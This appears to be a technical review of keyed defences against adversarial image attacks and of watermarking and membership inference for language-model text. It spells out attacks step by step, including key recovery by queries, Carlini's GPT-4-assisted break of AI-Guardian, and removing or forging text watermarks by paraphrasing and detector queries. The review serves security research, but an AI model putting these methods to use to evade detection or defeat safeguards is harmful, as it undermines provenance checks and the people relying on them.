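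A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker recalculates it after each small step. In projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, each step moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, ran 50 such steps against an ordinary classifier that correctly classified about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack fooled it on every image they tried.

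Many earlier defences cleaned up or altered the image before classification, without a key. AprilPyone and Kiya note that attackers defeated them partly because the altered image still resembled the original, so an attacker could ignore the alteration and still get a useful gradient. A secret rearrangement of the pixels is harder to ignore, because in the weighted sum above, an attacker who matches the weights to the wrong pixels changes the score about as little as random noise does.

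### Shuffling pixels with a secret key

Taran and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind in 2018. They shuffled all the pixels of an image with one secret permutation, and assumed that an attacker would know only part of the system. AprilPyone and Kiya report that the defence worked on small datasets of digits and clothing but destroys the layout of the picture. In their comparison, a classifier using it was only 65% accurate on CIFAR-10 images that no attacker had altered, and 10% accurate on those from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

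In *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), AprilPyone and Kiya introduced a method that preserves the layout by shuffling only within small blocks. The defender divides each 32-by-32 image into 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a block holds 48 numbers. The key seeds a random permutation of these numbers' positions, which the defender applies to every block. If a block had only three numbers, the permutation (3, 1, 2) would turn 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 into 0.9, 0.2, 0.5. The defender trains the classifier on shuffled images and shuffles each incoming image with the same key before classifying it, so no image ever needs to be unshuffled.

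A block of n numbers has n! permutations. For 48 numbers that is about 10^61, far too many to try. Larger blocks allow more keys but make the images harder to learn from. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94% with 2-by-2 blocks to 92% with 4-by-4, 85% with 8-by-8 and 74% with 16-by-16.

In the main test, the attacker knew everything, including the trained weights, except the key. The attacker shuffled an image with a guessed key, ran PGD on the result and reversed the shuffle. With 4-by-4 blocks, the classifier's accuracy was 91.55% on unaltered images, 89.66% on images attacked at ε = 8/255 and 61.60% on images attacked at ε = 32/255.

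The longer paper adds two transformations. Bit flipping inverts half the values in each block, so that dark becomes light, and the key determines which half. FFX encryption instead replaces the selected half with encrypted values. Both have far fewer possible keys than shuffling, because the key only determines which 24 of the 48 values in a block to change, which allows about 3 × 10^13 choices. With 2-by-2 blocks there are only 924 keys, and an attacker who has the weights could try them all.

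### Attackers who guess

AprilPyone and Kiya also tried several attacks designed against their defence. The table shows the percentage of images on which each one fooled the classifier that used 4-by-4 blocks.

| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys, judged on one image | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Random keys, judged on a batch of images | 4.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
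| One key, improved by swapping pairs | 3.7 | 77.8 | 3.3 |
| Gradients added up over 30 keys | 1.7 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Substitute model with the attacker's own key | 5.1 | 1.5 | 6.4 |

The swapping attack starts from a random key, swaps two positions at a time, and keeps a swap if the classifier gets more images right. The attacker runs ten rounds and tries 1,128 pairs in each. This broke bit flipping despite its trillions of keys, because a partly correct key improves accuracy. The secret delimiters in KIDS had the same weakness.

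Pixel shuffling withstood this search, but an attacker with the weights can search more efficiently. The attacker can replace the unknown permutation with a 48-by-48 table of adjustable numbers and train the table on labelled images, using gradients to adjust all 2,304 entries at once, until the unchanged classifier works well. The table only has to be close enough to the true permutation to give useful gradients.

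The attack with 30 keys borrows a method that works well against defences that pick a new random transformation for each image, but this classifier works properly with only one key. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, tested a pixel-shuffled model that classified 93% of images correctly with the correct key, but only 20% on average with 100 wrong ones. An attacker who adds up gradients over 30 wrong keys is therefore mostly using gradients from a classifier that isn't working properly.

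A substitute model avoids this problem because the attacker trains it with its own key, then hopes that images that fool it will also fool the target. The 5% success rate against pixel shuffling is encouraging for the defender. But AprilPyone and Kiya don't report how often the same images would have fooled an undefended target, so the rate may be low partly because the attack was weak. An attacker could also train many substitutes with different keys and look for a change to the image that fools them all.

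### What these attackers were not allowed to see

None of these attackers saw how the classifier answered with the correct key. Even those without the weights, who had to estimate gradients from the classifier's answers, got those answers using their own wrong keys. AprilPyone and Kiya state this assumption, but it is hard to reconcile with self-driving cars, one of their suggested uses. There, the key is built into the system, and anyone who can show the car a sign may see how it reacts.

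If the system reveals its scores, the attacker can change one pixel value at a time and record how the scores change. After 3,073 queries, the attacker can estimate the gradient of the whole system, including the secret shuffle, without knowing the key.

An attacker who also has the weights can recover the key itself in 47 queries. The attacker sends a black image with one bright value at position 1 of one block. The shuffle moves this value to one of 48 positions, and the attacker runs the public classifier on all 48 possibilities to find which one reproduces the returned scores. Repeating this for positions 2 to 47 reveals the rest of the permutation, since only one place is left for the last value.

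### One key for each device

Even an attacker who never sees the classifier's output may not need the key. If the classifier is a simple weighted sum, training it on images with shuffled pixels produces the same weights in a different order. The keyed classifier then responds to every original image exactly as an ordinary one would, so an attack prepared on the ordinary one works just as well. Shuffling affects convolutional networks because it breaks up the patterns among neighbouring pixels that they rely on, which also lowers their accuracy. A shuffle that didn't disturb learning at all would probably give little protection.

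MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, applied block shuffling to a vision transformer. (MaungMaung is the AprilPyone of the earlier papers.) They retrained a public model with a secret key, so that each phone or car could have its own version. They hope this would prevent an attacker who breaks into one device from using the same altered images against the others. They assume the attacker knows the architecture, the public model, the training data and the method, but doesn't know the target's key or query the target.

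They retrained the classifiers in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 87 million parameters, while LoRA trains only 1.4 million. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with attacks limited to ε = 4/255.

| Model | Unaltered images | Attack prepared on the public model | Attack prepared on a model with another key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, no key | 85.1 | 0.0 | – |
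| Full fine-tuning, 4-by-4 blocks | 83.4 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, 16-by-16 blocks | 82.0 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| LoRA, 4-by-4 blocks | 81.1 | 78.4 | 51.6 |
| LoRA, 8-by-8 blocks | 79.9 | 78.7 | 7.6 |
| LoRA, 16-by-16 blocks | 79.7 | 79.0 | 0.7 |

With LoRA and 16-by-16 blocks, an attacker with a different key defeated the model almost completely, even though the key had 768! possible values. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't fully adapt the network's first layer to the shuffle. Testing only an attack that used the public model would not have revealed the failure, because 79% of the model's answers were still correct under that attack.

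The fully fine-tuned models withstood the attacks, but the attack that took account of the defence did less damage than the one that ignored it. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the simpler attack, so this suggests that the better-informed attack was poorly optimised.

The network's design is another reason for doubt. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes weighted sums of the values in each patch. All three block sizes fit inside a patch, so rearranging the weights of the first layer would undo the shuffle. The keyed model would then have the public model's 85.1% accuracy, and the public model's attacker could fool it every time. Full fine-tuning apparently reached a different solution, but nothing in the method rules this one out, and better training might move the model towards it.

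MaungMaung and colleagues also mention a proposal by Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) that hardens keyed defences with implicit neural representations. These store an image as a small network that gives the colour at each position. The classifier uses this private encoding instead of the pixels. As with shuffling, the attacker may know the method but not the key.

### The three secrets of AI-Guardian

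Zhu, Zhang and Chen presented AI-Guardian at a leading security conference in 2023. The defence relies on three secrets, and Carlini recovered all of them in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023). He directed the work, and GPT-4, a language model, wrote the attack code.

AI-Guardian deliberately uses a backdoor, the kind of hidden trigger that poisoners plant. The defender chooses a mask M, which marks each pixel with 1 (keep) or 0 (replace), and a pattern Z, which supplies the replacement pixels. Together they turn an image x into

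t(x) = M·x + (1 − M)·Z.

The third secret is a permutation P of the labels. The defender trains one model f to classify ordinary images correctly, but to give the label P(y) to an image of class y when the pattern is present. If P(3) = 7, for example, a handwritten 3 with the pattern on it should come out as a 7. In use, the system adds the pattern, runs the model and reverses the permutation:

g(x) = P⁻¹(f(t(x))).

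An attacker may know f completely and query g for its scores, but doesn't know M, Z or P. Changes that fool f on ordinary images are supposed to fail once the pattern is in place.

An attacker can recover the mask because the system discards the pixels it replaces. Carlini's attack sends a black image, then one image for each pixel with only that pixel bright. If an image's scores are identical to the black image's, the mask covers its bright pixel. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so the attack takes 785 queries. Anagram's mask had a similar weakness.

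Carlini found the label permutation without querying the protected system, because training had built the permutation into the public model. The model has learned to change its answer from y to P(y) when the pattern appears, so it is unusually easy to find a small alteration that makes the model classify images of class y as P(y). For every pair of labels, the attack runs only ten gradient steps to search for one alteration that moves many images from the first class to the second. The easiest target for each class y is P(y).

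Once the attacker knows M and P, the pattern is the only unknown left in the formula. The attacker starts with a guess Z′, compares the scores it would produce with the scores the real system returned, and uses gradients through the public model to improve the guess. Each answer contains ten scores, so about 78 answers are enough to determine 784 pixels, and the attacker can reuse answers from the mask attack. The order of the steps matters, and Carlini's first attempt to recover the pattern failed because he hadn't yet worked out the permutation.

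Carlini trained 100 models to test each of the three steps, and every recovery was perfect. An attacker who has all three secrets can calculate gradients through the full system. Against the models that AI-Guardian's designers released, at a distortion limit of 0.25, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to zero. Carlini describes this as cutting robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%, and the designers acknowledged that the attack works.

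Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because its published results looked impossible. The designers reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with a distortion limit of 2.0, twice the full range of pixel values. At that limit, an attacker can replace any image with a picture of something else, so the attacks in the original evaluation can't have been working properly. The designers also never defined the set of possible keys or tried to extract the key through queries. Carlini cites an earlier checklist for evaluating defences, which allows a defence to have secrets only if an attacker can't learn anything about them by querying the system.

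This check applies to any keyed image defence. At a distortion limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so accuracy must fall to chance regardless of the key. If an attack doesn't reduce accuracy that far, the evaluator should fix the attack before trusting its results at smaller limits.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has no key. For each batch of training images, the learner attacks its own current model and then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. Formally, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

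the average over the data of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

If the attack takes ten steps, each training step needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The defender can publish everything afterwards, since the tests already assume an attacker who has the weights.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy substantially. AprilPyone and Kiya tested a fast version on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified 84% of unaltered images and 46% under PGD at ε = 8/255. In 2023, MaungMaung and colleagues took the three best adversarially trained ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking. These scored 77% to 79% on unaltered images and 58% to 60% under attack at ε = 4/255. Adversarial training also protects a model mainly against the kind of change used in training. MaungMaung and colleagues cite successful attacks on such models that used a different measure of the size of the change.

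These scores are upper limits because they come from the best attacks tried so far. Testing can't rule out a better attack that would lower them.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does come with a proof, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, the answer can't change unless the attacker moves the image by at least

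R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. R measures the total length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 930 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". The defender can be 99.9% confident that the true probability is at least 0.90, which leaves at most 0.10 for any other label. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. No change shorter than 0.32 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

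The proof works because a small move of the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies labelled "cat" from the rest, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. After a move of length r, the probability of "cat" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). With these numbers, this bound stays above one half until r reaches 0.32.

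The guarantee holds, but only for small changes. If the attacker spreads a change of length 0.32 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by about 0.006, or 1.5 brightness steps. The usual test lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps. Rotating a picture slightly can move it much further than 0.32, so the certificate doesn't cover such rotations.

As with a random audit, the defender has to draw the noise after receiving the image, but doesn't have to keep it secret afterwards.

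### Why the scores cannot be ranked

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, pixel shuffling scored about 90% and fast adversarial training scored 46%. The shuffled model faced an attacker with the wrong key, while the adversarially trained model faced one who knew everything about it. MaungMaung and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fair, but report that their keyed models outperform the others.

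The same accounting would make an ordinary classifier look secure if its designer kept the weights private and called them a key with millions of random-looking numbers. An attacker who tried to guess the weights would fail nearly every time, yet the classifier would be no better than before. Real attackers would train a substitute model or query the system, so an evaluation that leaves out these attacks mostly measures how hard the key is to guess.

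An attacker who has the correct key is attacking an ordinary network that was not trained on adversarial examples. AprilPyone and Kiya's undefended classifier failed on every image under such an attack, and a shuffled one whose key is known would probably do about as badly. A useful evaluation would therefore give each defence separate scores against attackers who have only a substitute model, attackers who can query the real system, and attackers who know the key. The last condition makes no difference to adversarial training, which has no key.

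A certificate can't be ranked against accuracy measured under an attack, because the certificate gives a lower limit on accuracy against the best possible attacker and the attack gives an upper limit. If smoothing certifies 40% of images and a keyed model classifies 90% correctly under some attack, the keyed model may be better or worse than the smoothed one against the best possible attacker.

### A detector with one secret bit per pixel value

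*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses a key to detect altered images rather than to classify them correctly. The detector scales each pixel value to a whole number and rounds it to a neighbouring prime. A secret bit for each pixel value determines whether it is rounded down or up. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

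The detector then finds the image's nearest neighbours among reference images twice, once by rounded pixels and once by a neural network's features. It measures how well the distances within one group of neighbours match those within the other. An adversarial change should alter the network's features a lot but the rounded pixels only slightly, so a poor match suggests an attack.

Kaul and colleagues report at least 95% accuracy on 12 of 13 kinds of attack, and 86% on blurred images. The detection rate was between 84% and 90% against an attacker who knew the architecture but not the secret bits, and who tried to keep the two groups consistent.

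The word "provable" in the title needs care. The central theorem says that, with high probability, the mismatch for an attacked image is at least

2θ(1 − θ) × (γ − D)², if γ is larger than D, and otherwise at least zero.

Here γ is the gap in distance between the image's nearer and farther neighbours in the network's features, θ is the share of neighbours on the far side of the gap, and D is the width of the neighbourhood in the rounded pixels. If an attacker finds a change that keeps γ below D, the theorem gives no guarantee. Kaul and colleagues describe their guarantees as local and dependent on explicit assumptions. They have proved these guarantees only for the features based on nearby neighbours, and a detector using those features alone did much worse than the full one. They also note that blur weakens detection and that the method takes more computation than simpler detectors.

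The secret bits may contribute less than expected from their number. The paper's CIFAR-10 example scales pixel values up to 10,000, and the largest gap between primes below 10,000 is 36. Rounding the wrong way therefore changes a pixel value by at most 0.0036, less than one brightness step. An attacker who guesses all 3,072 bits wrongly still gets almost the same rounded image and almost the same distances to its neighbours. Testing against an attacker who knows the bits would show how much of the detection rate depends on the key.

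### Secretly rearranged weights

*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) describes PARDEF, which applies a keyed permutation to the model's weights instead of the image. PARDEF protects a stored model from file tampering. It doesn't protect against adversarial examples, because the keyed step leaves the model's answers unchanged for every input.

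In a network with two hidden units, swapping both their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it usually has no effect either. PARDEF makes many such changes throughout the network, following a secret key. It also stores the weights in an error-correcting code and adds a little random noise when the model runs.

Duan and colleagues tested attackers who knew the method but not the key. On one CIFAR-10 model, an attack that flips a few stored bits made the undefended model misclassify 82% of the images it had previously classified correctly, compared with 40% for the protected model. For an attack that alters whole groups of weights, the figures were 93% and 51%. They say they aim to make tampering harder, not impossible. They do not consider tampering after the model has been loaded, and they assume that the key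 stays inside a protected area of the processor that leaks nothing.

The permutation helps against an attacker who has worked out in advance which weights of the original model to damage. It should help less against an attacker who has the rearranged file, a case Duan and colleagues allow for. The rearranged model is a working network, so this attacker can calculate which of its weights matter most without knowing their original positions. Much of the protection may therefore come from the error-correcting code and the noise.

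A message authentication code (MAC) with its key in the protected area would be a simpler way to detect tampering with a stored file. It can't repair the damage as an error-correcting code can, but the owner can load a clean copy instead.

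## Secret marks in text and datasets, and the tests that find them

To watermark a text, the defender uses a secret key to plant a faint statistical pattern in its words, then tests for the pattern later, when the text may have been shortened or edited. A message authentication code (MAC) is stored alongside a file instead, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

Watermarks have two main uses in training. They can help companies that build language models keep their models' own output out of the next model's training data, and they can help owners of a text collection show that somebody else trained a model on it.

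### How a language model marks its own text

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) change only this last step, so the provider doesn't have to retrain the model.

In the private version of their scheme, the provider applies a pseudorandom function (PRF), with a secret key, to the preceding token or few tokens. The output selects a fraction γ of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the remaining tokens are red. The provider adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before the model samples the next token. The green list changes from one position to the next because the preceding tokens change.

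Adding δ multiplies the odds of each green token against each red one by e^δ, which is 7.4 when δ is 2. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and many tokens would do equally well, the chance of drawing a green one rises from 25% to 71%. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack", and "Obama" is red, its probability stays above 93%.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It works out the green list at each position, counts the green tokens g among the T tokens of the text, and computes

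z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The null hypothesis is that someone wrote the text without knowing the lists. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, an unmarked text should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has a z of about 6.5. Under the normal approximation, the chance that an unmarked text has at least 90 is about 3 in 100 billion. The exact binomial calculation gives about 7 in 10 billion, which is about 20 times higher but still negligible.

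Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag text as watermarked when z exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The writer's style does not affect this rate, because the randomness comes from the key.

### Why repeated phrases count only once

The formula treats tokens as independent draws, but tokens in a repeated phrase aren't independent. Suppose a person writes a song with 100 tokens of verse and a five-token refrain that occurs 20 times in a row. For about 10% of keys, at least three of the refrain's five tokens are green. The refrain then contributes 60 or more green tokens and the verse about 25, so z is at least 5.7 and the detector wrongly flags the song as machine-written.

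Kirchenbauer and colleagues solve this by counting each token only the first time it follows a given context. This leaves about 105 tokens to count in the song, and z stays close to zero under most keys. Ignoring repeats can also make the detector more sensitive to marked text, because a model has little choice of words when it repeats a phrase, so the repeated tokens carry little of the mark.

Common phrases also recur from one document to the next. If the green list depends on one preceding token and the provider keeps the same key, "the" after "of" is green in every English document or in none. The calculated false positive rate is an average over keys, so a particular key may have a somewhat higher rate. A provider can check its key by running the detector on a large collection of text that people wrote before the model existed.

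### How much of the mark a text can carry

A model can favour green tokens only where it has a choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the choice at each position by a quantity they call spike entropy,

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + c·pₖ),

where pₖ is the probability of token k, c = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + (α − 1)γ), and α = e^δ. If S averages at least S* over a text, the expected number of green tokens is at least

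γαT·S* / (1 + (α − 1)γ).

When the model is certain of every token, S is 1/(1 + c) and the bound equals γT, the number of green tokens expected in unmarked text. In the experiments with half the vocabulary green, δ = 2 and 200 tokens, S averaged 0.81, which gives a bound of 142 green tokens. The model produced about 160 on average, well above the 128 needed for an alarm.

The detector caught 98.4% of these texts, and 99.4% in another run with a quarter of the vocabulary green. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy, typically because the model was reproducing a memorised passage or filling in a template. With δ = 1 and half the vocabulary green, the detector caught only 77%.

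*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text hashes the last four tokens with a secret key to get a seed, which determines several functions that each score every token 0 or 1. With three functions, the model draws eight candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the token with the higher score under the first function wins, with ties broken at random. The four winners compete under the second function and the last two under the third, and the final winner becomes the next token.

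When two different candidates meet in the first round, at least one scores 1 with probability 3/4, so the winner's average score is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a text and checks whether the result is above 0.5. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, every candidate is that token and the winner's average score stays at 0.5.

The tournament doesn't change the probability of any token when averaged over seeds, because each of two competitors is equally likely to win. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. On a smaller model, a version with 30 scoring functions increased the time per token by 0.57%.

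### Detectors that need no mark

An unkeyed detector of machine text uses statistical features of the writing, or a classifier trained on examples of human and machine text. It can be applied to the output of any model, including one run at home without a watermark. A watermark detector cannot distinguish unwatermarked machine text from human writing, because both get the same range of z values.

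An unkeyed detector has to use human writing as its null distribution, and people's writing varies. Dathathri and colleagues describe these detectors as inconsistent. They do poorly on kinds of text missing from their training data, and may more often wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing as machine-generated. The differences between human and machine text that they rely on may also shrink as models improve, so developers have to keep retraining them.

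An overall error rate can hide such problems. Suppose a detector flags 1% of human essays, and one essay in 20 is by a non-native speaker. The detector could be flagging 10% of the non-native speakers' essays and only about 0.5% of the others.

Error rates for the two kinds of detector are hard to compare. A watermark's detection rate applies only to output from a marked model, while a classifier's rates depend on the mix of writers and models in the test. The evidence for their false positive rates also differs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw no false positives in roughly 500 human texts at the settings above, which by itself shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. The figure of 3 in 100,000 comes from the calculation. An unkeyed detector has no such calculation, so its developers must measure the rate separately for each group of writers.

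Differences in false positive rate matter greatly to a company that filters its own output from training data. Among a billion pages written by people, a filter with a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 would remove 30,000, whereas one with a rate of 1% would remove 10 million, perhaps mostly from particular groups of writers. The company can run the watermark detector in private, so outsiders learn nothing from its results. Without a key, it could instead store everything its model writes and search for matches, though Dathathri and colleagues note that this raises privacy concerns. Neither method finds text from other companies' models.

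### Removing and forging the mark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how much editing a watermark can survive in a strict version of their scheme, where half the vocabulary is green and the model never uses a red token. Changing one token can make both the new token and the next one red, because the next token's list depends on the token before it. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens out of 1,000 can therefore create at most 400 red tokens, which leaves z at 6.3. An attacker without the key has only an even chance of turning each affected token red, so the same 200 changes create about 200 red tokens and leave z at about 19.

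An attacker can avoid this work by having another language model paraphrase the whole text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that anyone with an equally good model would have no reason to use the marked one. But rewriting a good essay is usually easier than writing one, so a weaker model may be enough.

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attacker who learns a watermark by querying the marked model and estimating which tokens the watermark favours. The attacker can then add these estimates to another model's scores to forge the mark, or subtract them while paraphrasing to remove it. Neither step requires further queries to the marked model. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) presents tests that let an outsider detect whether a model has a watermark without the key, evaluates them on seven schemes and five open models, and applies them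 to three deployed models.

Attackers may not need stolen information about a watermark to remove it. *MarkSec* (2026) tested attacks on four settings of the green-list watermark. The best attack using stolen information succeeded 60% to 83% of the time on a measure that accounts for text quality. Another attack using such information often removed the mark nearly as frequently as the best general-purpose method, but did worse when text quality was taken into account.

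Forgery requires more knowledge than removal, because the attacker has to choose tokens on the green lists instead of just avoiding them. A provider can make the lists harder to learn by basing them on more of the preceding tokens. By Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula, mapping every list for a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 2.5 billion tokens if each list depends on one preceding token, and 125 trillion if it depends on two. An attacker doesn't need the full map, though, since common phrases make up much of ordinary text. Longer contexts also make the mark easier to remove, because changing one token then changes the lists for several that follow.

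A forger who wants to embarrass a provider may not need to learn anything about the secret key. If the model writes a long answer that says a medicine is safe for children, the forger can insert the word "not" and the watermark will survive, because it is designed to survive small edits. A MAC check would fail on the altered answer. A watermark is therefore evidence that a model produced most of a text, but it can't confirm that the model wrote any particular sentence.

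### Who may run the detector

Kirchenbauer and colleagues allow for a public version of their watermark, in which everyone knows how to compute the green lists. Anyone can then run the detector, including a school or newspaper that wants to check texts itself. But people can also forge the mark by choosing green tokens, or remove it with the fewest possible changes.

In the private version, the provider keeps the key and outsiders submit texts for checking. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that the provider must watch for people who submit many slightly different versions of the same text. Suppose an attacker has the 200-token text with 90 green tokens, each green list depends on one preceding token, and the service reports z. The attacker replaces one token at a time and keeps only the replacements that lower z. On average, about 30 queries and 13 kept changes bring z below 4, even though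 the key stays secret. Without access to the detector, the attacker would have to replace about 45 tokens at random.

The provider can reduce this leak by returning only a yes or no, limiting queries, or serving only organisations it trusts. Using several keys protects against a different attack, in which someone studies the model's outputs. The provider picks one key at random for each response and tests every text against all the keys. With ten keys, the threshold must rise from 4 to about 4.5 to keep the same overall false positive rate.

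Providers can publish their method without publishing their keys, as Kerckhoffs recommended. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it would release SynthID's text watermark for other developers to build into their models, but cautioned that it was no "silver bullet". When Google released it, AIwire (2024) reported that the aim was to help developers recognise text from their own models. A teacher with a suspicious essay would therefore have to ask each provider. If 50 providers each had a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, an innocent student's essay would have about a 0.15% chance of being flagged by at least one.

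### Why membership inference lacks a null distribution

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on a particular document can try membership inference, which looks for signs of the document in the model's behaviour. The usual sign is a low loss, meaning that the model assigns the text a high probability. But a model also gives a low loss to clichés whose exact wording was not in its training data. So the author needs to know what the loss would have been if the company had trained the same model without the document.

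Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody outside the company can find this out for a large commercial model. The training data is secret, and even if it were public, retraining would cost too much. Comparing the document with articles published after the model's training ended doesn't help, because newer articles cover different events and may have a lower or higher loss for that reason alone.

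Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts has a subtler flaw. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random and might have chosen "Leo Osborne" instead. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the novels' publication led to many reviews and fan pages online. The test would falsely indicate that the company had used the books.

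Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, built the missing comparison for OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the last stage of pretraining. They then compared the resulting model with the official one, which was trained on the same data in the same order except for the replaced passages.

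The experiment shows that comparing one model with another can be badly misleading. arXiv papers that the researchers held out still gained 0.042 in average log-probability per token, just because the new model was trained on other arXiv papers. Inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than their held-out partners. An author who looked only for a gain would have wrongly accused the company of using the held-out papers.

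At a false positive rate of 1%, the basic test identified only 3.8% of the training documents that the model had seen once. Separate thresholds for each kind of text and a better statistic raised this to 31%, but these results relied on the exact comparison model, which no real author would have. Methods without a comparison model did little better than chance. This fits the conclusion of *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on benchmark contamination, that earlier reports of success came largely from how researchers chose their test sets.

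Evidence from many documents is much stronger. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% level with the exact comparison model, and 87 pairs with the public checkpoint from before the last stage. An author who has no matched documents might generate some, as *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes, but then has to separate the effect of training from the differences between real and synthetic writing.

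A positive result also shows less than an author might hope. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard audits can't distinguish whether a model saw an exact record or a close copy, which matters in a copyright dispute. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a low average error rate doesn't guarantee that an individual accusation is correct, and instead aims to control the share of false identifications. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) reports that someone who poisons the training data can also make membership tests give wrong answers.

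### Random markers supply their own comparison

An author can avoid most of these problems by marking the text before publishing it. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) have the owner of a collection append one random string of characters to every document. Later, the owner compares the model's loss on this string with its loss on many other strings drawn the same way. A model that wasn't trained on the collection should not have a systematically lower loss on the published string, so the losses on the unused strings form the null distribution.

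Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that this works. Let X be the set of possible strings, and suppose the owner claims a match if the published string is among the k with the lowest loss. For any fixed model, at most k strings can be in that group. If the owner drew the string uniformly and the model is independent of the draw, the probability of a false match is at most

k / |X|.

For example, a newspaper might give its articles a random nine-digit identifier. If that identifier is among the 10 million with the lowest loss, out of a billion possibilities, the result is significant at the 1% level. The newspaper can estimate the rank from a random sample instead of testing every possibility.

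The string must also not influence other writing, or the Harry Potter problem returns. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page's code, where crawlers will collect it but people are unlikely to read it.

The marker is unusual as a secret key because the owner publishes it. The test is valid because the owner drew the marker at random before the model was trained. Without that requirement, the owner could test a thousand strings on the finished model, pick the one with the lowest loss and claim to have used it all along. The owner can rule this out by depositing a copy of the marked collection with a third party before releasing it. The owner still has to keep secret which string is the marker, because a company that recognises it can delete it.

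### How often a model must see the marker

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes already in its training data. Hashes look random, and programmers often post them on websites. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred at least 90 times, at a false positive rate below 5%. Longer hashes needed fewer copies. One 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times had a loss more than ten standard deviations below the average for random strings, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only when they occurred more than 100 times.

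In smaller experiments, marking more documents lowered the loss on the string, but marking more than about 200 added little. The mark was weaker with more training data and stronger in larger models. Another kind of mark replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, a change readers can't see. These marks interfered with one another when several owners used the method, whereas random strings did not.

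A company may remove the markers unintentionally, because developers routinely delete duplicated text. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* that ten-character random strings survived two standard filters but not a third designed to find watermarks. One of the standard filters removed about half the copies of a repeated 100-token passage. An owner therefore has to weigh the statistical strength of a long marker against the risk that a filter will remove it.

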